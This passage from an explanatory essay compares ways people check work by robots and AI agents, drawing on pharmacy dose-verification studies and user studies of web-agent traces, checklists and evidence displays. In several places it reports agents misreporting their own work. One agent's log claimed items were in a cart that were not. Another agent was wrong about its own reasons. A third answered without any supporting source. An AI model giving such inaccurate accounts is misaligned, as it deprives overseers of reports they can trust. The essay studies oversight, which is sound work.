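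Yu and colleagues measured how often the model completed its tasks, not how often it treated unfinished tasks as complete, so their results don't show how much the guidance helped. The advice is still sensible, because a command can finish without the job being done, as in the earlier example of the engineering file.

A depth camera can replace some of this guesswork. *Cybo-Waiter* (Ren, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that measures the distance to each visible point and estimates where objects are in three dimensions. To check whether a cup is on a table, for example, software can calculate the height difference between them. The robot may also use an AI model to assess the picture, but reliable measurements take priority. If the two results conflict, the robot looks again before it reports success.

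A depth camera would have settled the question in 2017, but it measures only the surfaces that face it, so it can't measure a gap hidden behind a part. It can show that a gripper is touching a cup, but not how firmly.

### What a syringe can show

Hospital pharmacies have dealt with similar problems for years, and mistakes there have killed patients. To prepare an injectable drug, a technician, or in some hospitals a robot, may dissolve a powder, draw the liquid into a syringe and inject it into a bag of fluid. Somebody has to confirm that the bag contains the right drug in the right amount. But Fan, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of technology-assisted versus manual sterile compounding on safety and efficiency*, point out that most of the drugs are clear, colourless liquids, and that nobody can verify the injected amount by eye afterwards.

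In one old method of checking a dose, the technician injects the drug and then pulls back the plunger of the empty syringe to show the pharmacist how much it contained. A technician who mistakenly injected 3 mL instead of 5 mL could still pull the plunger back to 5 mL. The syringe would then look the same as if the dose were right, so the pharmacist could not detect the mistake from it.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Pictures don't cut it for medication safety* reports that between 1% and 10% of American hospitals still use the syringe pull-back method. Rita Jew, president of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), told the magazine that some pharmacies use it even though they have a system for photographing their work. A photograph of a pulled-back syringe records the dose the technician claims to have used, but it doesn't make that claim more reliable. In an ISMP survey, the difficulty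 respondents mentioned most often was that pharmacists couldn't check preparations accurately by indirect methods like pull-back.

A photograph of the full syringe before the injection is much better because it shows the liquid itself, but it has to be sharp. ISMP's *Guidelines for Sterile Compounding and the Safe Use of Sterile Compounding Technology* (2022) call for images in which the pharmacist can easily read the syringe markings, drug names, lot numbers and expiry dates. *Implementation and evaluation of a gravimetric i.v. workflow software system* (Reece, Lozano and colleagues, 2016) cites an evaluation of another system in which nearly 36% of the detected errors involved blurry or missing images. The medicine may have been fine in those cases, but nobody could tell from the pictures. People also misread syringes. Fan and colleagues cite research in which people were wrong by at least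 one mark 4% of the time.

Even a perfect photograph of a full syringe doesn't show which clear liquid is inside or how much of it later reaches the bag. Pharmacies use barcodes to identify the liquid and scales to measure the amount.

| Evidence | Which drug? | How much did the technician draw up? | How much went into the bag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulled-back syringe | Unknown | The technician's account only | The technician's account only |
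| Photograph of the full syringe | Unknown, unless the vial is also in the picture | Yes, as accurately as the marks allow | Unknown |
| Barcode on the vial | Yes, if the technician used the vial they scanned | Unknown | Unknown |
| Weight before and after each step | Unknown | Yes, if the drug's density is known | Yes, if the drug's density is known |

A barcode and a scale catch different mistakes. If 10 mL of a drug should weigh 10.5 g, a syringe containing only 9 mL will be about 1 g too light. But 10 mL of a different drug with the same density would weigh the right amount, and only the barcode would reveal the mistake.

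### How many errors each method finds

Reece and colleagues studied 15,843 doses prepared at a cancer centre in Houston with a system that combines barcodes and weighing. The system found 1,126 errors: 797 by weighing the drug, 292 by scanning barcodes, and 37 by weighing the liquid used to dissolve a powder. Many of these errors would probably have done no harm, because the system flagged any syringe in which the weight of the drug was more than 4% from its target.

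Staff reported 49 errors in another 51,037 doses that they prepared without the system. Their reports left out any error that somebody corrected during preparation, and the two sets of doses involved different drugs, so the counts don't show that the system was 74 times as good at finding errors.

Fan and colleagues made a closer comparison at a cancer pharmacy in Toronto. Technicians there used to hold each syringe up to a video camera for a pharmacist to check, and later switched to barcodes, weighing and photographs.

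| Type of error | Found with video checks | Found with the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount in the syringe | 5 of 1,350 (0.4%) | 18 of 1,565 (1.2%) |
| Wrong amount injected into the bag | 0 of 1,236 | 11 of 1,272 (0.9%) |
| Wrong drug | 5 of 1,350 (0.4%) | 0 of 1,565 |

These figures include only the errors that somebody found. If technicians drew up wrong amounts equally often in both periods, the video checks found only about a third as many of these errors as the scale did. Some were probably too small to see, but one syringe held 88% less than it should have. In all 11 injection errors, the bag received between 5% and 15% too little of the drug, which the old method could not detect.

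The zero in the last row is misleading. Technicians scanned each vial twice, but the system recorded only failures of the second scan, so wrong drugs caught by the first scan don't appear in the data. The zero may mean the barcodes worked very well. The system also couldn't distinguish some brands of the same drug, which matters because four of the five drug mix-ups under the old method involved two brands of one cancer drug.

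Experiments can show how many errors a check misses. In *Reliability of chemotherapy preparation processes* (Carrez, Bouchoud and colleagues, 2017), 11 people prepared syringes with harmless substitutes for cancer drugs. A second person's visual check missed three of seven dose errors, while weighing caught all five errors in the sessions that used it. This favours weighing, but the numbers are very small. A method that misses 45% of errors would still catch five in a row about one time in twenty.

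None of these studies covers pharmacists who check dispensed tablets by image, and those pharmacists may have quite different error rates. Many tablets have a distinctive colour, shape and code, so a photograph can show much more about them than about a clear liquid. But if the tablets are in a pile, a photograph from above shows only the top layer.

Better evidence can also take longer to produce. In Toronto, the average time to mix a preparation rose from 275 to 355 seconds. Pharmacists spent about 22 seconds on the photographs, the same as they had spent on video, and about eight seconds less on inspecting the finished product. They could also look at the photographs when it suited them instead of stopping other work whenever a technician called. But in Houston, the technicians' production time and the pharmacists' checking time each fell by more than a third. The pharmacy there had already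 been weighing drugs and attaching printed slips by hand, so it had more paperwork to eliminate.

### Errors that disappear before the final check

Suppose a vial contains 1,000 mg of powder, and a technician should dissolve it in 50 mL of liquid to get 20 mg per mL. The patient needs 500 mg, which is 25 mL. If the technician adds only 40 mL, each millilitre contains 25 mg, and the 25 mL in the syringe contains 625 mg, an overdose of 25%. (This ignores the small volume of the powder itself.)

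If a technician adds too little liquid to a powdered drug, the solution is too strong, but the barcode on the vial is still correct and a photograph of the syringe still shows exactly 25 mL. Weighing the syringe would barely help, because the stronger solution weighs almost the same. To catch this error, the pharmacy has to measure the liquid when the technician adds it to the powder. Reece and colleagues found that their old process lacked this check, so pharmacists had assumed that the concentration was right.

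The new system in Houston weighs the liquid, calculates the actual concentration, and corrects for deviations of up to 15%. If the technician adds 45 mL, the system reduces the amount of solution to draw up from 25 mL to 22.5 mL, so the patient still gets 500 mg.

It is therefore safer to measure at each step that could hide an error. A drug-mixing robot in *Robotic Therapy* weighs the mixture after dissolving a powder, after diluting it and at the end. Whether every check is worthwhile may depend on the pharmacy. According to *Evaluating An Automated Compounding Workflow Software for Safety and Efficiency*, the final weighing in Houston found no deviations, but the same kind of check in Toronto found the 11 injection errors.

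Even careful weighing doesn't guarantee the right mixture. *Pitfalls and Inherent Biases in Liquid Handling Robotics* reports that two laboratory robots dispensed water with an error of less than 0.5%, but when a robot diluted a stock solution, the results differed from an analyst's by up to 10%. Weighing a finished bag with several ingredients can also miss errors, because 1 g too much of one ingredient can cancel out 1 g too little of another. A chemical test measures what is in the bag. *Evaluating and improving the accuracy of pediatric infusion dose* cites research that tested morphine infusions for newborns this way and found doses over the limit from both hospital wards and pharmacies.

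### When a picture is enough

A picture is enough to check a property if the property is visible, the camera is in the right place at the right time, and the image is sharp. An overseer can use a photograph to check that a shelf has all its brackets or that a label has the right name on it. Pharmacists still look at finished bags for stray particles, which would be too light to register on a scale.

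Smaller errors need sharper images. The fixed camera on the real robot in LLM4Robot-Bench takes pictures 640 pixels wide. If a picture covers a metre of table, each pixel covers about 1.6 mm, so a charger 1 mm out of line with its socket may look aligned. People who judged the real robot by eye passed all three of its attempts to align a charger. In simulation, where software applied a fixed tolerance, the model passed two out of three. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the way they judged the attempts.

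A picture can also be taken too early to show whether a result will last. In one simulated trial, the robot nested two cups correctly, but they toppled over after it let go. Ren and colleagues' robot accepts a result only if it holds for several frames in a row. This removes momentary errors in the camera's measurements, but at 30 frames per second, ten frames cover only a third of a second. To check whether the cups are stable, the robot has to let go, move its hand away and wait.

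Some actions leave no visible result. In one of Yu and colleagues' tasks, the robot has to pull a drawer out by 5 cm and push it back. Photographs taken before and after would look the same whether or not the robot had done this. In another task, it has to turn a stack of books through a full circle while pushing it across a table, and a photograph taken afterward wouldn't show whether the books had turned. An overseer who has to check the action needs a video or a sensor that records the movement. If only the final position matters, as it usually does with a drawer, a photograph is enough.

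Other properties never show in a picture. A loose bolt can look the same as a tight one, so the inspector needs a torque wrench, which measures turning force. A plug can look fully inserted without making electrical contact, and the easiest test is to switch on the appliance. Yu and colleagues' robot had to lift a piece of jelly without crushing it, and the people judging the real trials could only look for visible damage.

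Trying something out is often the most convincing check, because it tests what the customer cares about and doesn't require anyone to know how the work could have gone wrong. But one success shows only that it worked under those conditions. Some tests also use up the product. A pharmacy can't analyse a whole bag of medicine and then give it to the patient, and a factory can't set off every airbag it sells, so they can only test samples.

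## Should the overseer see the result, the evidence or every step?

An AI agent that works in a web browser can give an overseer far too much evidence. Software can save every page the agent opens, every click it makes and every reason it gives, so somebody has to decide how much of that record to show the person checking the answer.

Products differ widely in how much of an agent's work they let users see. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents. Ten gave users a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning, and six showed only a summary of the reasoning. For many agents sold to businesses, it was unclear whether customers could inspect individual runs. According to the index, ChatGPT Agent provides a trace of all its activity, and OpenAI keeps the agent's screenshots and browsing history in the conversation until the user deletes them. Google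 (2025) calls scrolling through such records "tedious". Agents on Antigravity, its software development platform, instead produce task lists, plans, screenshots and screen recordings for the user to review.

An example from *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) shows what each form of record is good for. A student asks an agent to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit on Apartments.com. The agent applies the student filter and sorts the results by price, but it searches Highland Park, a different city, and reports an address there.

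| What the student sees | What the student can check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Whether the apartment exists and what it costs | Where and how the agent searched |
| A link to the website | What the page contains now | Often the location, filters and sort order the agent used |
| A screenshot | What was on the screen at that moment, perhaps including the location | Anything outside the picture, and pages without a screenshot |
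| A summary | Whether the agent's approach makes sense | Whether the agent really did what the summary describes |
| The full trace | Every recorded search, including the one in Highland Park | Apartments the agent never came across |

The trace contains the mistake, but the student has to find it among the clicks, failed attempts and repeated searches. Parts of the trace may also be wrong, because although the browser produces the page addresses and screenshots, a language model writes the reasons and often the descriptions of what happened. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that 10% of the time an agent was wrong about why it had done something, and that it sounded confident anyway. Most of the developers they interviewed never deliberately read an agent's reasoning while it worked.

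### Ten wrong answers in twelve attempts

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find mistakes made by Magentic-UI, an agent that controls a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent along the way. They could see its plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, regular screenshots and a final answer. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve calculations about aquarium passes.

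In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart held only two. The participant could have found the error by looking at the cart, but not by reading the log more carefully.

The aquarium task was to work out how much a family with two young children would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. If the ticket costs $25 and the agent guesses $20, the saving it reports over four visits will be $20 too low for each child who needs a ticket, even though its arithmetic is correct.

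Some of the trouble came from the request, which didn't make clear which ticket price to use. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed this disagreed about what to do, with suggestions such as using the average or the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents could get a different price. Two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. No display can show whether the agent chose the right price until somebody decides which price the family wants.

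### A flowchart, citations or a checklist

In the second study, participants judged answers that the agent had already produced. The researchers replaced the long trace with one of three shorter displays, although people could still open the full trace:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, and clicking on an action opened the relevant screenshots.
- A text with citations explained the answer, and clicking on an underlined phrase opened the screenshots that supported it.
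- A checklist, which the researchers call a specification, showed whether the answer met each requirement of the task and listed the assumptions the agent had made. For a train ticket on a Friday, one requirement would be that the agent had searched for trains on that day.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
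| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

The checklist did best, but it also took the longest. People using it went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, so the extra reading may partly explain why they caught more mistakes. A more serious weakness of the comparison is that each display came with its own three tasks, and the mistakes in the checklist tasks may have been easier to find.

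The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. Looking up the ticket prices, multiplying by four and subtracting the cost of the passes is a reasonable way to do the aquarium task. But the plan looks the same whether the prices are right or wrong, so it isn't evidence that the answer is correct. One participant preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other two displays gave an unjustified impression of confidence.

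Diagrams of a process can work well in other settings. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to check an AI model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Participants detected 73.5% of the errors when the reasoning was plain text and 85.6% when it was a diagram linking each number to the calculation that used it. They were also slightly faster with the diagram, at 58 seconds per problem instead of 65. Two other interactive layouts, one with highlighted steps and one resembling computer code, fell in between.

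The difference probably comes from where the errors were. Zhou and colleagues' diagram contained the numbers and calculations, so a wrong step was visible in it. In the agent's flowchart, the mistake was often in a detail behind one of the actions, such as which page it had read. The mathematics solutions also had only four to seven steps, and the problem contained everything needed to check them. Showing every step makes sense under those conditions. However, 90% of the solutions in the collection contained an error, so people may have looked harder for mistakes than they would in ordinary work.

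### Faster, but no better at finding errors

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. They could use the web freely.

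| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People were slightly more accurate with the new interface because they rejected no right answers when using it, compared with two when using the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that they caught the same number of wrong answers with either interface, 13 of 24.

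People found errors about 41 seconds faster with the new interface, but there were so few participants that the true saving could be zero. The increase in confidence is more worrying, because someone who has missed an error but feels confident will probably approve the answer, rather than check again or ask a colleague as they might if they felt unsure.

The ticks on the checklist may have contributed. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand and followed the agent's account even when it was wrong, because a real system might make the same mistake. Users therefore saw a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly, which is the same difficulty as with the cheapest fridge.

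Letting people use the web may also have reduced the new interface's effect. Many of them did the task themselves, which would have helped them find errors with either interface. Some said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

### Showing only the pages that matter

HANSEL, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, shortens long traces by keeping only the pages that contributed to the agent's answer.

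Two researchers spent about 20 hours going through 96 runs by web agents to find out how much of a trace that would be. They counted a step as evidence if someone would need it to trace or verify how the agent reached its answer. The agents took about 12 steps and visited five pages per run on average, but only 25% of the steps and 42% of the pages were evidence. The rest included homepages, scrolling, failed attempts and searches the agent later abandoned. These were short tasks, and an agent that works for hours could leave a much longer trace.

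HANSEL uses a language model to select the evidence pages. It then opens each page live and repeats the agent's searches, clicks and filters, so the user sees the page roughly as the agent did, with the important parts in red. In the apartment example, the student sees "Highland Park" highlighted in the search box and can correct it to Detroit there, without setting the other filters again.

Unlike a screenshot, a live page may change after the agent visits it. If an apartment's price has gone up, the student sees the new price, which is useful for choosing an apartment but could make the agent's correct answer look like a mistake.

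Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL with 14 people, who each worked on eight tasks. In half of the tasks the agent's answer was wrong, and people had to submit the correct one. They used HANSEL for half of the tasks and an ordinary interface with the answer and source links for the other half. They could open the full trace in both interfaces.

| | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when people submitted a correct answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
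| Correct answers submitted | 75% (42 of 56) | 82% (46 of 56) |
| Correct answers submitted when the agent was wrong | 61% (17 of 28) | 68% (19 of 28) |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The time saving was almost the same when the researchers included the tasks that people got wrong. The difference in accuracy was two extra corrections out of 28, which was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance.

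The recordings suggest how people spent their time. In 10 of the 42 tasks that people got right with the ordinary interface, they went straight to a web browser and began doing the task themselves. Nobody started this way in the tasks they got right with HANSEL. Others using the ordinary interface kept switching between the trace and the browser to repeat the agent's steps. One participant reproduced the agent's sorting and filtering one step at a time.

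A faster check can be valuable even if it is no more accurate. At these speeds, an overseer could check about 28 answers an hour with HANSEL instead of 21. An overseer who doesn't have time to check every answer should therefore find about 30% more errors. The benefit could disappear if the extra confidence leads a company to drop another safeguard, such as a second review.

Both research teams found faster checking and higher confidence without a clear improvement in accuracy. But 12 or 14 people are too few to rule out a useful improvement, and both experiments encouraged people to be careful. In the HANSEL study, a researcher was present throughout and participants knew they were supposed to submit correct answers. People checking an agent's work alone at the end of a workday may rely much more heavily on the selected pages.

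### Linking statements to their sources

Many agents produce a report instead of a single answer, so the reader has dozens of statements to check. Links to sources can save the reader from searching for them, but only if the reader uses the links. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. With every system, the students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time, yet they were mostly satisfied with the answers.

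A link is weak evidence that an answer is right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six AI models on questions about the news. GPT-5 included a link in 97.8% of its responses and was accurate 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro included one in 84.7% and was accurate 93.7% of the time. Yet in an experiment described in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), sources made people more confident in an AI system's answers. Checking those sources helped them judge when to rely on the system, but they still accepted some wrong answers.

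Most links lead to a whole page, where the reader still has to find the relevant sentence. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a method that links individual numbers to cells in a table. A language model writes a placeholder wherever it needs a value from the data. For a summary of the company's ledger, the model might write "The company spent [repairs, May] on repairs", and an ordinary program would replace the placeholder with £4,200. A reader who hovers over the number sees which cell it came from. The model can't miscopy the number, but it can still choose the wrong cell.

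The model should create each link as it writes the text. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also tried adding links afterwards by searching the table for each number. In summaries of basketball games, this produced the right link less than half the time, because the same number often appears in several cells. The model's placeholders pointed to the right cell more than 99% of the time.

The researchers then asked 60 people to check basketball summaries, some of which contained a number from the wrong cell. With the links, people took about 20% less time on average and felt slightly more confident, but they were no better at telling whether a summary contained an error. These results are much like those for web agents, although this study was larger and the work was quite different.

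SymGen leaves the words around the numbers unchecked. Suppose the summary says repair spending "rose to £4,200" in May, when the figure for April was £4,500. The link confirms the £4,200, but spending actually fell. *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (2026) describes using a program to calculate comparisons such as "faster than" from the data, so that readers can trace them back to the figures. In the ledger summary, the program would choose between "rose" and "fell" by comparing April with May. The reader would still have to check that the program was comparing the right months and that the ledger was correct.

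Research papers are harder to link in this way because their claims often rest on other papers. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) presents citations that open in stages. The reader first sees an excerpt from the cited paper and can then open the sources that the excerpt cites. In a lab study, people using this system wrote substantially better corrections of AI-generated claims than people using a chatbot that answers questions about papers, with similar effort. The additional evidence may have helped here because correcting a claim requires more engagement with the source than approving or rejecting it.

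### Who chooses the evidence?

Somebody or something has to choose what to include in any display shorter than the full trace. In Google's Antigravity, the agent that does the work also produces the material for checking it. Google says this material gives the user the "necessary and sufficient context" for reviewing the work. But a screen recording leaves out whatever happens off the screen, and the agent decides what to record. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise a similar objection to software tests. If an AI model writes both the program and its tests, the tests are not independent evidence, and the user has to check them too.

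AI models can also be poor at identifying what their answers are based on. For *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) worked with journalists who use AI to extract officers' names from police records on the use of force. The records cover more than 3,500 cases, and one document can run to dozens of pages, so the journalists want to see only the passages behind each name. The researchers asked three models to list the sentences that supported their answers to questions about other documents, then repeated each question using only those sentences. The answer stayed the same in 53% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. These were older models, and newer ones may do better.

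Their system, BLIP, uses this test to select sentences. It searches for a short set that still produces the same answer, and stops when removing any one sentence would change the answer. Trying every combination would take far too long, so BLIP uses shortcuts that keep the cost close to that of asking the original question.

Text that is enough to make the model give an answer may not be enough to show whether the answer is right. For example, page 12 of a police report might name Officer Anderson, while page 30 explains that this was a mistake and that another officer was involved. If the model overlooks the correction, BLIP can select the sentence on page 12 and leave out page 30. A journalist who reads only the selection will then see support for the wrong name.

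HANSEL has the same limitation. Its instructions to the language model state that the evidence "does not need to establish that the final answer is correct" and that the model should leave out blocked pages and abandoned searches. This shortens the display, but an overseer sometimes needs those pages. If an agent looking for the cheapest fridge can't open one shop's website, the buyer would want to know that the search was incomplete.

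The selection can still reveal some gaps. In one run, an agent was asked to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia, and it answered from general knowledge rather than from any page it had visited. An empty evidence display would show the user that nothing supported the answer.

HANSEL's model also makes mistakes when it follows its instructions. Across the 96 runs, it selected 227 pages, and the researchers judged that about 45 of them were not evidence. It missed about 29 of the 211 pages that were evidence. An unnecessary page wastes a few seconds of the overseer's time, but a missing one may hide an error, and the overseer has no obvious way of knowing that it is missing. So it would make sense to accept more unnecessary pages in exchange for fewer omissions.

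A person can choose part of what the display shows by writing the requirements before the agent starts. If the student lists "in Detroit" as a requirement, the display has to include something about the location, even if the agent or another model would have left it out. The list won't cover everything. In the first Magentic-UI study, several participants changed their requirements partway through. Assumptions are even harder to list in advance, because many concern choices that nobody expected the agent to face.

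The full trace is still useful as a backup. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study liked it least of the four displays, but those who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first on average. An overseer could read the full traces of a random sample of runs and compare them with the selected evidence to estimate how often the selection leaves out something important. If a sample of 30 runs contains no such omissions, the rule of three suggests that they occur in fewer than about 10% of all runs.

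## Do overseers check better when they are shown more?

An overseer may approve a wrong result because the information that would have exposed the error was missing from the screen, because they didn't open it, or because they opened it but didn't take it in. Adding information directly helps only in the first case. To measure how often each failure happens, researchers have to know which facts a complete check requires and record which of them people look at.

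### Checking a life-support system

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, did this with the simulated spacecraft mentioned earlier. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a life-support system that normally ran by itself. When part of the oxygen or nitrogen supply broke down, for example because a valve leaked or a sensor failed, an alarm went off and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared, so they couldn't give a fault their full attention.

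Fourteen students worked without help. The other 42 had an automated aid that displayed a diagnosis with each alarm. One version only named the fault, another also listed what to do about it, and the most automated version carried out those steps itself once the student confirmed the diagnosis. All the students had learned to find faults by hand. The researchers told those who had the aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

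The researchers worked out which readings a student needed to confirm or reject each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings and others required three or four. For the hardest faults, two readings still left two possible causes, and the student had to make two adjustments to the system to tell them apart. Readings stayed hidden until the student clicked on them and disappeared after ten seconds, so the computer could log which ones each student opened before ordering a repair. A student who opened three of four necessary readings would score 75%.

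While the aid was right, the students opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average. The share was 97.6% for the simplest faults, 93.1% for those of medium difficulty and 91.1% for the hardest. The last figure also counts the adjustments, which students with the most automated aid tended to skip. As the session went on, students opened fewer readings that were useful but not necessary, while the share of necessary readings they opened stayed about the same. They seem to have learned which information they could do without.

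After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. The share ranged from 36% to 50% across versions of the aid, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to tell that it was wrong. Requiring everyone to open those readings could therefore have helped only the other 7.

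Over all 19 faults, students with the aid still got about 98% right, compared with about 91% for students working by hand, because they got nearly every fault right when the aid did. Whether students are better off with the aid depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis does and whether the aid fails on the faults that matter most.

### Looking without seeing

The students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, but those who missed it did not. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the second group kept checking out of habit, without paying attention to what the readings showed. Telling people to look for longer might not help, because noticing the contradiction may be what made the students look longer. Both groups had spent about the same time per reading until the aid failed, so a supervisor couldn't have used that time to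 predict who would miss the error.

A second experiment, with 88 students and only the most automated aid, tested this explanation. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had checked and how the readings compared.

Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened everything they needed. Of the five who had, four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings.

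Memory is an imperfect test of attention, because a student might have noticed the low flow, dismissed it, and then remembered a normal value that matched the decision. But the timing data from the first experiment also suggest that people didn't notice the contradictions, since someone who noticed one would probably have paused over it.

The aid had given half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. In the groups that worked with the aid for longest, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. The students who had seen an early failure slowly regained trust in the aid while it was right, but they still checked nearly all the necessary readings. How much overseers say they trust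 a machine may therefore be a poor measure of how carefully they check it.

In an earlier experiment with a similar simulation, skipped readings were a much bigger problem. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report that 23 students opened only 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis.

| Experiment | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | Had not opened everything | Had opened everything |
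|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% | 80% of them | 20% of them |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 43% (18 of 42) | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 6 | 5 |

It isn't clear why the results differ so much, since students in all three experiments had plenty of practice and a warning that the aid could fail. Manzey and colleagues mention another earlier study in which only 21% followed a wrong diagnosis. These experiments show that both failures are common, but not which will be more common in a particular workplace.

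In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had been opening 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who missed it. A record of what overseers open can therefore show who is skipping checks, but not who is looking without paying attention.

Experiencing one kind of failure also didn't help people catch another. In training, half of Bahner and colleagues' students had an aid that sometimes failed to raise the alarm. When this happened again later, 18% of them missed the fault at first, compared with 80% of the other students. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others and followed its wrong diagnosis just as often.

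### When checking takes too much effort

People may skip a check because it takes too much effort for what they expect to gain. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its path through the maze. Whenever the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

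Showing people the path made no difference to how often they accepted wrong answers in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, and no clear difference in mazes of 25 by 25. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. This makes sense because solving a small maze takes about as little effort as checking someone else's path, while in a large maze the path saves a long search.

The form of the information mattered as well as its content. Some participants received the path as written directions next to the maze, such as "left, up, right, up". The directions contained the same evidence as a highlighted path, but participants had to match every word to a square. They accepted wrong answers about as often as participants who saw no path.

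Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers offered 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. So some of the errors at the lower rate happened because people decided that checking wasn't worth the trouble, like the worker in the earlier example who does best by delegating without checking.

In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. That is a small sample. If each person saw three wrong answers, as the design implies, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7% for the true rate of accepting them. The result is also of limited practical use, because software that can detect where a path crosses a wall could reject the answer without asking a person.

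The mazes were easier to check than much real work because a wrong answer always came with a visibly wrong path. In real work, an AI system can give a wrong answer with a convincing explanation. Still, the experiments show that the rate at which people accept wrong answers varies, and that whether the same facts help can depend on how hard they are to use.

*Check the box!* (2023) reports an experiment on how far software should condense information. Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The opening screen showed half of them a single suitability percentage for each applicant, and showed the others separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The software overrated two applicants for each job and underrated one, but people could discover this only by opening further pages.

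| | Single percentage | Three ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the opening screen, first job | 106 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.17 | 4.28 |
| Time on the opening screen, second job | 63 seconds | 106 seconds |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.26 | 4.43 |

People spent much longer on the screen with three ratings, but the differences in correct choices could be due to chance. The paper still recommends less condensed data to improve decisions, which its results don't support. The three ratings gave people more to read without giving them what they needed to find the errors, and both groups had the same further pages. The task was also fairly easy, so a better display could have helped only a little.

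People who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants. The pages may have helped them, or careful people may both read more and choose better. A warning about possible errors led people to open 15 detailed pages instead of eight for the first job. They rated their own decisions more highly but didn't choose significantly better applicants, which gives some reason to doubt that the pages helped.

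### Explanations that make an answer checkable

AI systems can also explain their answers, which should in theory help people decide when to accept them. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that for decisions about individual cases, an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. In the paper, "helps" means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

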